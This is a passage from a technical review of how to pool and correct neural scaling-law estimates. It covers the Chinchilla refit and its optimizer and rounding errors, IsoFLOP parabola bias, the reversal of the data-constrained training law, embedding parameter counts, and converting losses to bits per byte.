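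The choice of design also changed the recommended compute allocation. In one pair of Chinchilla fits on Wikipedia text, the allocation exponent was 0.36 with the narrow design and 0.68 with the varied one. The higher figure is no more trustworthy than the lower one, because its fit put E at zero, the lowest value allowed.

Results on other people's models are less encouraging. The team drew subsets from ten public collections of training runs, some with models far larger than its own. With the target at 100, varied subsets beat narrow ones of equal size in only 50 percent of comparisons, and in 47 percent for the five collections of fully trained runs. One possible reason is that no formula is exactly right, and the resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of a better-conditioned fit. The case for excluding every study with κ above 100 is much weaker than the case against using a single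 ratio, which rests on a proof and doesn't depend on these comparisons.

### What the screening found

Of the 24 usable designs, 11 passed and 13 failed. Three of the failed designs used a single ratio of 100 tokens per parameter, and nine of the other ten had a κ between 120 and 380. These counts depend on the conventions used. Using β = 0.28 for every study gives 14 passes and 10 failures, while weighting by run gives about 9 passes and 15 failures.

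Both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's designs pass the test. The test can't help explain why their allocation exponents differ, because it covers only the law in N and D, and Kaplan's team took its exponent from the lowest losses at each level of compute. Passing also doesn't guarantee correct coefficients, since the original fit to Hoffmann's runs and Besiroglu's refit give quite different values of β even though the runs have a κ of only 18.

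For a meta-analysis, it makes sense to record κ for each study, exclude single-ratio designs when pooling α, β or a, and check whether leaving out the other high-κ studies changes the result.

A study that fails the screen can still provide useful information about the trend along its own ratios. A single-ratio study can supply ψ and a common exponent, or a curve of loss against compute at that ratio. Magnusson and colleagues trained their DataDecide models at 100 tokens per parameter. A law with compute as its only variable predicted their 1-billion-parameter models with a relative error of 6.5 percent, compared with 231 percent for a five-parameter law in N and D. Laws fitted to failing designs can even predict accurately outside the range of those designs. Bhagia's team predicted the loss on test tasks for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to within 5.2 and 6.6 percent, at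 ratios of 571 and 385 tokens per parameter.

Claims that depend on separating N from D deserve less weight. Hu and colleagues tested ratios of 10 to 60 training tokens per parameter and recommended 192. Their κ is about 330, and 192 is about three times the largest ratio they tested. A meta-analysis could use their loss curve within the tested range and give the recommendation very little weight. The raw runs from a study that fails the screen can also help if another study trained comparable models at different ratios, since the combined runs may cover a wide enough range.

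### Selective reporting

Reviewers in medicine often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its standard error. Precise studies should cluster together, and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides. If journals reject small studies that found no effect, one side will be sparse. Cochrane, which publishes the handbook, advises using the plot only when there are enough studies and cautions that an uneven plot doesn't prove publication bias.

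The method fits scaling laws poorly. A null result would mean that loss doesn't improve with scale, which few teams set out to test, and an allocation exponent of 0.5 isn't obviously easier to publish than one of 0.6. The plot could also look uneven for reasons other than publication bias. Studies with small budgets use small models, which can give different exponents, especially if N leaves out embeddings. Reported standard errors are unreliable too. Hoffmann's faulty parametric fit would look like the most precise study in the plot because its interval is tiny.

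Selection on clean fits is a more plausible worry. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* summarises exponents only from fits with an R² above 0.7 (R² is the share of variation that a curve explains). For lasso, a form of linear regression, fewer than a quarter of all fits exceeded 0.8, yet those that passed the filter have an unremarkable median exponent of 0.52. If the paper didn't state this limitation, a reader would see an ordinary exponent for a method that mostly didn't follow a power law. A high R² can also favour the wrong design. In the experiments with 1,900 models, the narrow design fitted its own training runs better, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, but predicted the held-out runs worse, at 0.837 against 0.932.

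Dropping inconvenient data has a similar effect. Li and colleagues list teams that left out their smallest models, early checkpoints or badly performing outliers. Teams can have good reasons to do this, since a model early in training may not follow the law yet. But the choice can change the estimate, as with the five outliers that shifted the implied allocation exponent in Besiroglu's refit. If a team tries several cutoffs and publishes only the neatest curve, readers can't tell that it tried the others.

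The reanalysis of public runs in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage* shows how such choices can accumulate even when a team discloses them. The team tested whether a larger advantage in the spread of tokens-per-parameter ratios went with a larger advantage in prediction. Its first estimate, from three studies, was an 8 percent effect with an interval that included zero. The team then reopened its list of candidates and added more collections. Five collections of fully trained runs gave an estimate of 40 percent, with an interval of 24 to 52 percent, while all ten collections gave 4 percent, with an interval that again included zero. The added studies met the stated criteria, but the team decided to look for them after a disappointing result, which readers know only because it published its log of changes. The 40 percent figure therefore deserves some scepticism.

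Companies also withhold results for commercial reasons. In Li's survey, the papers on Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws, Gopher, PaLM 2 and Llama 3 came with no training code, analysis code, checkpoints or metric scores. Some industry teams share more, such as Clark and colleagues at DeepMind, who released their analysis code and scores. It is hard to know whether the missing results would raise or lower an average, but they probably include many of the largest and best-tuned runs, which are the most relevant to a forecast.

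Analysts can still run several checks:

- **Count the runs.** Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, but the published plot yields only 245, so about 155 are unaccounted for. A gap like this is a reason to ask the team what it left out.
- **Refit with other choices.** Where runs are public, an analyst can restore the dropped points, move the cutoffs and report the whole range of exponents.
- **Compare open and closed studies.** If papers that release their runs give systematically different exponents from those that don't, selection is one possible explanation.
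- **Test predictions on later models.** A team can't tune its curve to runs that didn't exist when it published. The later models need a similar training recipe for the test to be fair.
- **Ask how extreme the missing results would have to be.** Suppose eight equally weighted studies average 0.50. One unseen study would need an exponent of 0.68 to move the average to 0.52, while two unseen studies would need only 0.60 each.

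## Chinchilla refits and other replication failures

Hoffmann and colleagues' parametric fit was wrong, but the error was found only when Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit. It had looked sound because the runs cover a wide range of tokens per parameter, the formula is the usual one, and the paper explains how the team fitted it.

### Recovering the runs from a figure

Hoffmann's team never released its list of runs, but it did publish a scatter plot showing each run's model size and compute by position and its loss by colour. The plot is a vector graphic (a file of drawing instructions), so anyone can read the position and colour of each point from the file. Besiroglu's team used the axis labels to convert positions to model sizes and compute, and the colour scale to convert colours to losses. It then calculated the number of tokens from C = 6ND. The scale has only 256 colours, which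 limits the precision of the losses to about 0.01 nats. One axis also has no tick marks, so the team had to assume that each label was level with its value.

This gave 245 runs. The team left five of them out of its main fit because their losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of runs with similar compute. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, but the team couldn't explain why their losses were so high.

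It then followed Hoffmann's fitting procedure. For each run, let r be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the observed loss. The procedure scores the miss with the Huber loss, which measures how badly the formula fits and shouldn't be confused with the language model's own loss:

Huber(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001.

The fit penalizes small misses by their square and larger ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate it. The threshold between the two, δ, is so small that most runs probably count as larger misses. Reading a loss of 2.5 nats from the colours can by itself cause an error of 0.4 percent, four times δ. The fit runs an optimizer from 4,500 different starting combinations of coefficients and keeps the result with the lowest total score.

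| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.018 |
| Log-likelihood on the 240 runs | 562 | 838 | 880 | |
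| Optimal tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget | 93 | 59 | 18 | |

The team estimated the standard errors with a bootstrap, refitting the law to 4,000 random samples of 240 runs, each drawn with replacement from the 240 recovered runs, and measuring how much the coefficients varied. The refitted coefficients jointly differ from Hoffmann's unrounded ones by far more than chance would explain (p < 10⁻⁴⁸), though only E and β differ clearly when tested individually. The test assumes that the recovered runs are a fair sample of the 400 or more that Hoffmann's team trained, which nobody outside DeepMind can check.

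Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that Hoffmann's fit implies a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while their own fit implies about 20. The exact figures depend on the budget, as the table's last row shows. Hoffmann's parametric fit also contradicted the rest of the paper, since the team trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter and its other two methods also pointed to about 20.

### Rounding and an optimizer that stopped early

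Part of the problem is that the Chinchilla paper prints β as 0.28, while comments left in its source files give 0.2849. This small difference matters because β is an exponent on D, the number of training tokens. At 100 billion tokens, D^0.0049 is about 1.13, so rounding inflates the data penalty by 13 percent, from 0.30 to 0.34 nats. With the rounded value, the law predicts a higher loss than most of the runs had.

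The log-likelihood in the table measures how probable the recovered losses are under each law, and higher is better. Restoring the missing digits closes about 87 percent of the log-likelihood gap between the printed law and the refit. It corrects the recommended allocation much less, lowering it only from 93 to 59 tokens per parameter. A reader who looked only at the fit could easily conclude that rounding explains the whole discrepancy.

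The rest comes from the optimizer, which stops when another step would improve the score by less than a set tolerance or when the slope is nearly flat. Hoffmann's team averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them, which leaves the minimum in the same place but makes every improvement several hundred times smaller. The scores were already tiny, since a run whose predicted loss is off by 1 percent has a Huber loss of about 0.00001. The optimizer therefore stopped before it reached the best fit, while the score was still slowly improving. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu's team published the first version of its paper.

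The same mistake explains the paper's narrow interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Hoffmann's team had also used a bootstrap, but the optimizer barely moved from its starting point on each resample, so the resamples all gave nearly the same estimate. With the refit's level of noise, an interval this narrow would require more than half a million training runs.

### What the error would do to a pooled estimate

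An 80 percent interval is 2 × 1.28 standard errors wide, so a width of 0.001 implies a standard error of about 0.0004, compared with 0.018 in the refit. Because weights are proportional to the inverse square of the standard error, the faulty study gets roughly 2,000 times the weight of the refit.

If a reviewer pools the faulty estimate, 0.454, with ten sound studies that each report 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, the pooled estimate is 0.4543. The ten studies together have less than half a percent of the weight, and it would take about 2,000 such studies to bring the pooled estimate halfway to 0.513.

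A random-effects model would reduce the imbalance because it adds the variance between studies to each study's own variance. If true exponents varied with a standard deviation of 0.03, the faulty study would have only 1.4 times the weight of a sound one, but its wrong estimate would still count for more than any correct one.

Reviewers can catch an implausibly small standard error with simple arithmetic. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so multiplying the standard error by that square root should give similar values in similar studies. The result is about 0.28 for the refit (0.018 × √240) but about 0.008 for Hoffmann's fit, and no plausible difference in noise could explain that gap.

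### Checking the correction

The refit relied on colours read from a plot, and errors in reading them might have caused the wide interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, built software that reads the stored coordinates of points and converts them using the axis ticks. They recovered 115 runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper that plots loss against model size, so they could get the loss from a point's height rather than its colour. The extracted values are typically accurate to three to four significant figures. The refitted exponent was about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with 0.046 for the earlier refit's 80 percent interval.

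This rules out imprecise reading as the source of the wide interval, but it isn't independent evidence about the exponent, because the points come from the same experiments. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting the fit to each resample from the full-data solution. This shortcut should do little harm if the optimizer then runs to the new minimum, so their result fits well with the early-stopping explanation. Some later teams avoid the risk by refitting each resample from scratch, as *Practical Scaling Laws* does for its 200 resamples.

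Starting the search from many points doesn't guarantee the best fit either. On four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that a standard search ended with a fitting score between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible one. Fits with nearly equal scores can also extrapolate very differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how far errors in the model sizes could have distorted the results. Hoffmann's paper lists the parameter counts and dimensions, such as the number of layers, of 50 models. The standard formula for calculating parameter counts from these dimensions gives results that differ from the listed counts by 3.6 to 15.2 percent for every model. A modified formula, which counts five attention matrices per layer instead of four, matches 44 of the 50. The team refitted the scaling law with each of the three sets of counts,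 and none of the five coefficients changed significantly.

The team then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways:

| Change to the counts | Main effect on the fit | Effect on optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all by a constant | A changes, α hardly does | Higher or lower at every budget |
| Add a constant to all | A and α both change | Rises or falls with compute |
| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | α changes in inverse proportion | Rises or falls with compute |
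| Add random noise to each | Much wider uncertainty | Higher and less certain |

Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor is the mildest of these changes. With the refit's coefficients, overcounting every model's parameters by 15 percent lowers the optimal ratio by about 13 percent, from 20 tokens per parameter to 17, and does not change the exponent a. Stretching the range of model sizes affects a pooled exponent more. If a study overstates that range by 10 percent on a logarithmic scale, α falls from 0.348 to 0.316 and a rises by more than one standard error, from 0.513 to 0.536.

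The exponent a changes much more under larger distortions. Schaeffer's team stretched and compressed the range of model sizes by up to a factor of about three on a logarithmic scale, which gave values of α from about 0.11 to 1.10. If β stays at 0.366, a falls from about 0.77 to 0.25 across that range. Adding or subtracting up to 40 million parameters has a smaller effect, with a between about 0.43 and 0.65. These cases are extreme, since a threefold stretch turns a 100-fold range of sizes into a million-fold one, and 40 million parameters is nearly the size of the smallest model. The team concluded that Hoffmann's main results are robust, which seems right for the 15 percent ambiguity in the parameter counts. The tests provide little evidence about other choices in the analysis, because the team used Besiroglu's code throughout.

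### Why parabolas miss the optimum

Hoffmann's three methods agree once the parametric fit is corrected, but this is less reassuring if one of the other methods is also biased. Czech and colleagues examined the IsoFLOP method, which fits parabolas and is often called Approach 2. DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and many academic groups have used it.

An IsoFLOP curve isn't quite a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size relative to the true optimum. At a fixed budget, the size penalty shrinks as e^(−αw) and the data penalty grows as e^(βw). Near the optimum the loss is approximately

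L ≈ L* + c·[w² + ((β − α)/3)·w³],

where c is a positive constant. If α and β are equal, the cubic term vanishes and the curve is symmetric, so a parabola fitted to evenly spaced points finds the right minimum. If α is larger, the loss rises faster on the side of small models than on the side of large ones. The parabola can't bend unevenly, so its lowest point shifts toward larger models, and the method recommends too few tokens.

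The size of the shift follows from fitting the parabola by least squares. For 15 evenly spaced model sizes, from 1/k of the true optimum to k times it, the estimated optimum shifts by about

0.114·(α − β)·(ln k)²

in the logarithm of model size. The table converts this into an error in the optimal number of tokens.

| Exponents | ±2-fold sizes | ±4-fold | ±8-fold | ±16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
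| Refit (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) | +0.1% | +0.4% | +0.9% | +1.6% |
| Hoffmann as printed (0.34, 0.28) | −0.3% | −1.3% | −2.9% | −5.1% |
| Strongly unequal (0.465, 0.155) | −1.7% | −6.5% | −14% | −24% |

Czech's team simulated the last two rows without noise and got almost the same errors at both ends of the range: 0.3 and 5.1 percent for Hoffmann's exponents, and 1.7 and 23 percent for the strongly unequal ones. Real studies mostly fall between the ±4-fold and ±8-fold columns. The bias is therefore small for ordinary language models if the refitted exponents are right, but it can be large for models trained on several kinds of data, such as text and images, where α and β often differ more.

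The shift changes every estimated optimum by the same factor, whatever the compute budget, so it biases the level of the estimates but not the allocation exponent a. A reviewer pooling a can ignore this bias, while one pooling tokens per parameter can estimate it from the formula and correct for it.

Badly placed model sizes are a bigger problem. Researchers have to guess where the optimum lies before they train anything, and they may guess wrong. If every set of sizes is off-centre by the same factor, the exponent is again unaffected. If the guesses get worse as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. In one simulation, the centre of the sampled range moved from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimal number of tokens at the largest. When the exponents were also strongly unequal, the predicted number of tokens at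 10^24 operations was off by up to 35 percent. Czech and colleagues point to signs of off-centre sampling in the published curves from Hoffmann's team, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

For Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, the team recovered the runs from Meta's plot, fitted parabolas, and got the same exponent for tokens that Meta had reported, 0.537. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas put the optimal number of tokens about 60 percent higher than a fit of the whole Chinchilla form did. If the full fit is right, the difference wastes 6.5 percent of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90 percent interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). After the team removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve was nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed. Nobody has trained both versions of the model at that scale, so the waste is estimated from the fits and has not been measured.

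### A more stable way to fit the whole curve

Fitting the whole Chinchilla form avoids the parabola, but it's also the procedure that failed in Hoffmann's paper. Czech and colleagues show why it's delicate. In one of their noiseless examples, the fit was 3.5 × 10^11 times more sensitive to the steepest combination of coefficients than to the flattest. The flattest combinations are almost entirely changes in A and B, so an optimizer can find the exponents and then stop because the fit is barely improving, while A and B are still far from their best values.

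Their method, called VPNLS, searches only over α and β. Once these are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are known numbers for each run, and the Chinchilla form is linear in the other three coefficients. Linear least squares then gives the best E, A and B directly, with no starting values or stopping rule. The basic version also keeps these three coefficients from going negative. VPNLS tries a grid of pairs of α and β, solves for E, A and B at each pair, and refines the best pair. A grid of 1,024 points allows 32 values for each exponent, but only four values per coefficient if it has to cover all five. In the example above, the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions falls to about 11.

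The team tested the method on noisy simulated runs with strongly unequal exponents and drifting model sizes. Over 9,216 fits per method, the worst error in a was 34 percent with VPNLS, 44 percent with Hoffmann's procedure run properly, and 716 percent with parabolas. The first two had about the same typical accuracy. In a separate test under ideal conditions of equal exponents and perfectly centred sizes, the estimates from parabolas still had about eight times the variance. All these simulations assume that the Chinchilla form is exactly right, which favours methods that fit it directly.

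Even with a reliable optimizer, the estimate of a depends on which runs are included and how prediction errors are scored. Czech's team applied VPNLS to the 217 recovered Chinchilla runs below 10^21 operations and got a = 0.567. Scoring the prediction errors on a logarithmic scale gave 0.557. Both are more than two standard errors above the refit's 0.513, and close to the 0.57 implied by Besiroglu and colleagues' coefficients when they put the five outliers back. With 1,000 times the compute, the optimal model grows 35-fold if a is 0.513 and 50-fold if it is 0.567. The refit's standard error of 0.018 covers sampling noise but not these choices, which can change a by about as much as Hoffmann's original error did.

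### Advice that reversed after a refit

Hoffmann's error stayed within one fit, but a law can also fail because its inputs come from somewhere else. Developers who run short of text often train on it several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues extended the Chinchilla form to this case. Their law replaces the number of tokens with an effective number that levels off as the repeats add up. It treats model size in the same way. Let U be the compute-optimal model size for the unique text available. A model (1 + R) times that size has an effective size of

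U·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))],

where the fitted constant R* determines how soon extra parameters stop helping. According to this law, developers with limited text should choose smaller models and train them for more epochs than the ordinary Chinchilla law would suggest.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues did their own runs for *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion. They traced the disagreement to the base law. Muennighoff's team trained hundreds of models but took its five Chinchilla coefficients from points scraped from Hoffmann's figures. Both teams used C4, a large collection of web text, but their tokenizers, data preparation and training code differed. Lovelace's team refitted the base law to the 29 Muennighoff runs that used each token only once, then refitted the rest of the law on top of it.

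| | Borrowed base law | Base law refitted to own runs |
|---|---|---|
| R², single-epoch runs, base law only | 0.711 | 0.989 |
| R², all runs, base law only | 0.445 | 0.861 |
| R², all runs, with effective tokens and parameters | 0.791 | 0.931 |
| R* for parameters | 5.31 | 3,294 |

The change in R* explains the reversal. With R* = 5.31, a model ten times larger than U counts as only 5.3 times larger, so developers following the law would choose small models. Raising R* to 3,294 makes the same model count as almost exactly ten times larger, which removes the supposed penalty for size. With a budget of 25 billion unique tokens, developers following the refitted law would train larger models for fewer epochs.

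The adjustment for model size had looked useful because it compensated for a poor base law. Adding effective tokens and parameters raised R² by 0.346 with the borrowed coefficients but by only 0.070 with the refitted ones. Twenty-nine runs aren't many for five coefficients, but forcing α and β to be equal gave the same R² of 0.989, so the better fit doesn't come from the extra flexibility.

Lovelace and colleagues also tested the new advice by training models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the optimum under their law was 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, while under Muennighoff's form, fitted to the same data, it was 950 million parameters and seven epochs. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower, and the model chosen using their law also had the lower loss at the two smaller budgets they tried. This supports the new direction at small scale, but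 the reversal at 25 billion tokens is still a prediction.

Other papers have borrowed Hoffmann's coefficients. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of inference costs and carbon emissions that used the faulty fit, a small open model whose developers used it to choose the model's size, and several pieces of their own organization's research. A reviewer who finds such a paper should trace its coefficients back to the original runs, since the paper adds no new evidence about scaling and may contain the same error.

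### Rules for a failed replication

A replication can fail even when the original was right. The refit of Hoffmann's law is convincing because it explains how the wrong numbers arose, and the original team agreed. Czech's team likewise reproduced Meta's exponent before criticising the method behind it. If a replication only reports a different number, the two studies may have used different runs or scoring rules, and the reviewer should treat the gap as uncertainty until someone finds the cause.

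Once the reviewer knows the cause, the best of four options is to correct the estimate, if the study provides enough information. The reviewer can correct for missing digits or a shifted parabola. Correcting an early-stopped fit requires rerunning it on the original data, and in this case only Hoffmann's team has the complete list of runs.

If the reviewer can't correct an estimate, they can replace it with a refit to recovered runs or with another result from the same paper that the error doesn't affect, such as Hoffmann's IsoFLOP exponent of 0.49. The replacement should enter the pool only once, even if several papers have analysed the same runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), for example, fits another formula to 235 of the 245 recovered Chinchilla points.

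Down-weighting an estimate means keeping it but giving it a larger standard error. This suits a suspected problem that nobody can measure, such as IsoFLOP curves that look off-centre in a paper with no public data. The added error should be as large as the plausible bias. Down-weighting is a poor response to an error of known size and direction, because the pooled estimate still moves toward a number the reviewer knows is wrong.

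Exclusion is for studies that are clearly wrong and can't be repaired. It loses information and lets reviewers remove results they dislike, so they should set the grounds for exclusion in advance, as with the inclusion rule.

The reviewer should then report the pooled result under every available option. The table below combines Hoffmann's study with four invented studies, which have exponents of 0.49, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.55 and standard errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. The last column shows how much the optimal model size grows with 1,000 times the compute.

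| Treatment of Hoffmann's parametric fit | Value and standard error used | Pooled a | Model growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as published | 0.454 ± 0.0004 | 0.454 | 23-fold |
| Correct using all original runs | Not publicly available | | |
| Replace with the refit | 0.513 ± 0.018 | 0.508 | 33-fold |
| Replace with the refit including outliers | 0.567 ± 0.032 | 0.515 | 35-fold |
| Down-weight to the refit's precision | 0.454 ± 0.018 | 0.487 | 29-fold |
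| Down-weight to cover the known error | 0.454 ± 0.06 | 0.503 | 32-fold |
| Exclude | | 0.505 | 33-fold |

Replacing the fit, excluding it or heavily down-weighting it all give a pooled exponent between 0.503 and 0.515, so the choice among them hardly matters in this example. Keeping the published value changes the result a great deal. Giving that value an ordinary standard error removes most of the change, but the pooled exponent is still about 0.02 lower than with the refit.

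## Converting model sizes, compute and tokenizers to common units

Sound estimates can disagree because the studies measured different things. Suppose four studies report allocation exponents of 0.50, 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75, and the last two left embeddings out of their parameter counts. The standard deviation is 0.13. If including embeddings lowers the last two exponents by 0.23, the standard deviation drops to 0.01. A random-effects model fitted to the unconverted exponents would treat nearly all of the original spread as real variation between studies. It would then give forecasters a very wide range, even though they know how they count their own models' parameters.

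Before pooling estimates, reviewers should convert them to common units wherever algebra allows, and model only the remaining differences as heterogeneity. Conversion works best on individual training runs, where the size of each model is known. Published exponents are harder to convert because changing how model size is counted affects small models much more than large ones.

### Embeddings and Kaplan's exponent

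A model's embedding table has V·d parameters, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the model's width, the number of values that represent a token inside the network. The rest of the network has about 12·l·d² parameters, where l is the number of layers. If depth grows in proportion to width, the rest grows as d³ while the table grows only as d, so the table's share shrinks as models get larger. Applying the usual formula to the dimensions that Schaeffer and colleagues list for the Chinchilla runs gives about 42 million parameters for the smallest model, including 16 million in the embedding table, and about 15 billion for the largest, including 165 million in the table.

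Pearce and Song summarized this relation as

N_total = N + 47,491·N^(1/3),

where N leaves out the embeddings. They estimated the constant from the Chinchilla model sizes. When they also let the data choose the power, it came out at 0.34, close to the one third that the geometry predicts.

"Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" puts N_total into the Chinchilla loss formula but measures model size and compute without embeddings, as Kaplan's team did. In the smallest models, embeddings make up almost all the parameters, so N_total grows only as N^(1/3), where N is the non-embedding count, and the model-size term in the loss shrinks as N^(−α/3). Optimal model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Replacing α with α/3 gives a = 0.366/(0.116 + 0.366), or 0.76. In very large models the embeddings hardly matter, and a returns to 0.51. The paper's formula for the local exponent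 gives the values in between.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as share of total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The exponent rises before it falls because the benefit of enlarging the counted part of a model changes with size. Doubling that part raises the total size by only a quarter in the smallest models but nearly doubles it in the largest. In the middle of the table, this benefit increases as models grow, so the optimal size grows faster than usual.

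Kaplan's models covered most of this range. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models of similar sizes, took the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a single power law. The exponent was 0.78 with Besiroglu's coefficients and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Putting both exponents in Kaplan's units therefore removes most of the gap between 0.51 and 0.73.

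They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters each. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 for the same runs. This is good evidence that the counting rule alone can produce a gap of this size, although the models were tiny and had a context length of only 16 tokens.

The same approach produced a compute–loss exponent of 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057, and Hoffmann's original coefficients give 0.066. Kaplan's formula, which omits irreducible loss, also fits the simulated losses well at small scale when compute excludes embeddings. Pearce and Song suspect that this is why Kaplan's team chose it.

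Pearce and Song's simulated exponent of 0.78 overshoots Kaplan's by 0.05, or a factor of 1.4 in model size over a 1,000-fold rise in compute. The two original studies also used different training text, tokenizers, position embeddings, warmup schedules and ways of counting operations. Pearce and Song argue that these differences matter less, but did not simulate them. Porian and colleagues reran the experiment and found that counting the last layer closed only part of the gap. The constant 47,491 applies to Chinchilla's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 would raise the constant to about 75,000 for models of the same shape, and move the point where embeddings make up half the model from 10 million to 20 million parameters.

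So no fixed correction turns one kind of exponent into the other. Subtracting 0.23 would be far too much for a study of models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, where the table suggests a correction of about 0.01 to 0.02. If the runs are public, the reviewer should recompute N and C for each one and refit. Otherwise, the next best choice is a simulation with the study's own model sizes and vocabulary.

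Even a "total parameters" figure needs checking, because some models have separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted only one table in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, on the grounds that nearly all the vocabulary's computation happens in the output layer. The choice matters most in tiny models. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) studied models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters and switched to a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, because a 50,000-token vocabulary would have needed many more parameters than the rest of the network.

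### From nats per token to bits per byte

Losses from different tokenizers aren't comparable, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions. The remedy is to divide by a unit that belongs to the text. Computers store text as bytes, and a plain English letter takes one byte. Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, based their conversion on the observation that a test text contains the same amount of information however a tokenizer divides it. In the notation used here,

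bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

Dividing a loss in nats per token by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits per token, and dividing that by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. A loss of 2.3 nats per token is 0.75 bits per byte if the tokens average 4.4 bytes, but 0.92 if they average 3.6. The model with the shorter tokens would need a loss of 1.88 nats per token to match the other.

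The number of bytes per token has to be measured on the test text, because the same tokenizer produces longer tokens on plain English than on code or on a language that was rare in its training data. The loss also depends on how much context the model has. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large text collection and uses bits per byte as its preferred measure, notes that tokens later in the input have lower losses because the model has more context for them. If two studies both test on windows of 2,048 tokens, but one averages 4.4 bytes per token and the other 3.6, their models get about 9,000 and 7,400 bytes of context, which slightly favours the study with longer tokens.

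Bits per byte doesn't remove every effect of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, measured it for untrained models, which give every token the same probability. A larger vocabulary increases the bits per token but reduces the number of tokens, and these effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score was lowest, at 3.24 bits per byte, with a vocabulary of about 24,000, and it was 3.93 with about a million. Because the models were untrained, these differences come from the tokenizers, which are built from data so that common strings become single tokens.

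They also proved that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions get identical scores, and untrained models get equal scores. Bits per byte has the first two, which are enough for converting units. The head start from a good tokenizer is a real difference between systems, so the meta-analysis should treat it as a moderator.

### How conversion changes the fitted law

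If a study uses one tokenizer throughout, the conversion divides every loss by the same constant. The Chinchilla form becomes

L/(b·ln 2) = E/(b·ln 2) + [A/(b·ln 2)]/N^α + [B/(b·ln 2)]/D^β,

where b is the number of bytes per token. The constant rescales E, A and B and leaves α and β alone. At 4.4 bytes per token, the refitted Chinchilla law goes from E = 1.817, A = 482 and B = 2,085 to E = 0.596, A = 158 and B = 684. If the reviewer also measures training data in bytes, B increases by a further factor of 4.4^β, or 1.72, to 1,176. The allocation exponent and the exponent of reducible loss stay the same, so a reviewer who pools only those can skip this conversion. The parameter count still needs attention.

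When the vocabulary grows with the model, so does the number of bytes per token, and a single conversion factor no longer fits every model. Suppose a team's smallest model has 100 million parameters and 3.6 bytes per token, and its largest has 10 billion parameters and 4.4 bytes per token. If the refitted law, converted to bits per byte, described both models and data were unlimited, the larger model's loss would be 24 percent lower in bits per byte but only 7 percent lower in nats per token, because its tokens are longer. Measured per token, the size penalty would shrink with an exponent of about 0.30 instead of 0.35, and E, which is supposed to be constant, would rise by 22 percent from the smallest model to the largest. A reviewer can correct this by converting each model's loss with its own bytes-per-token ratio before fitting, but not by converting the published coefficients.

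### Tokens per parameter or bytes per parameter

The best data-to-parameter ratio can be expressed in tokens or bytes per parameter, and a team that changes its tokenizer needs to know which of the two to keep constant. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) designed a large experiment to find out.

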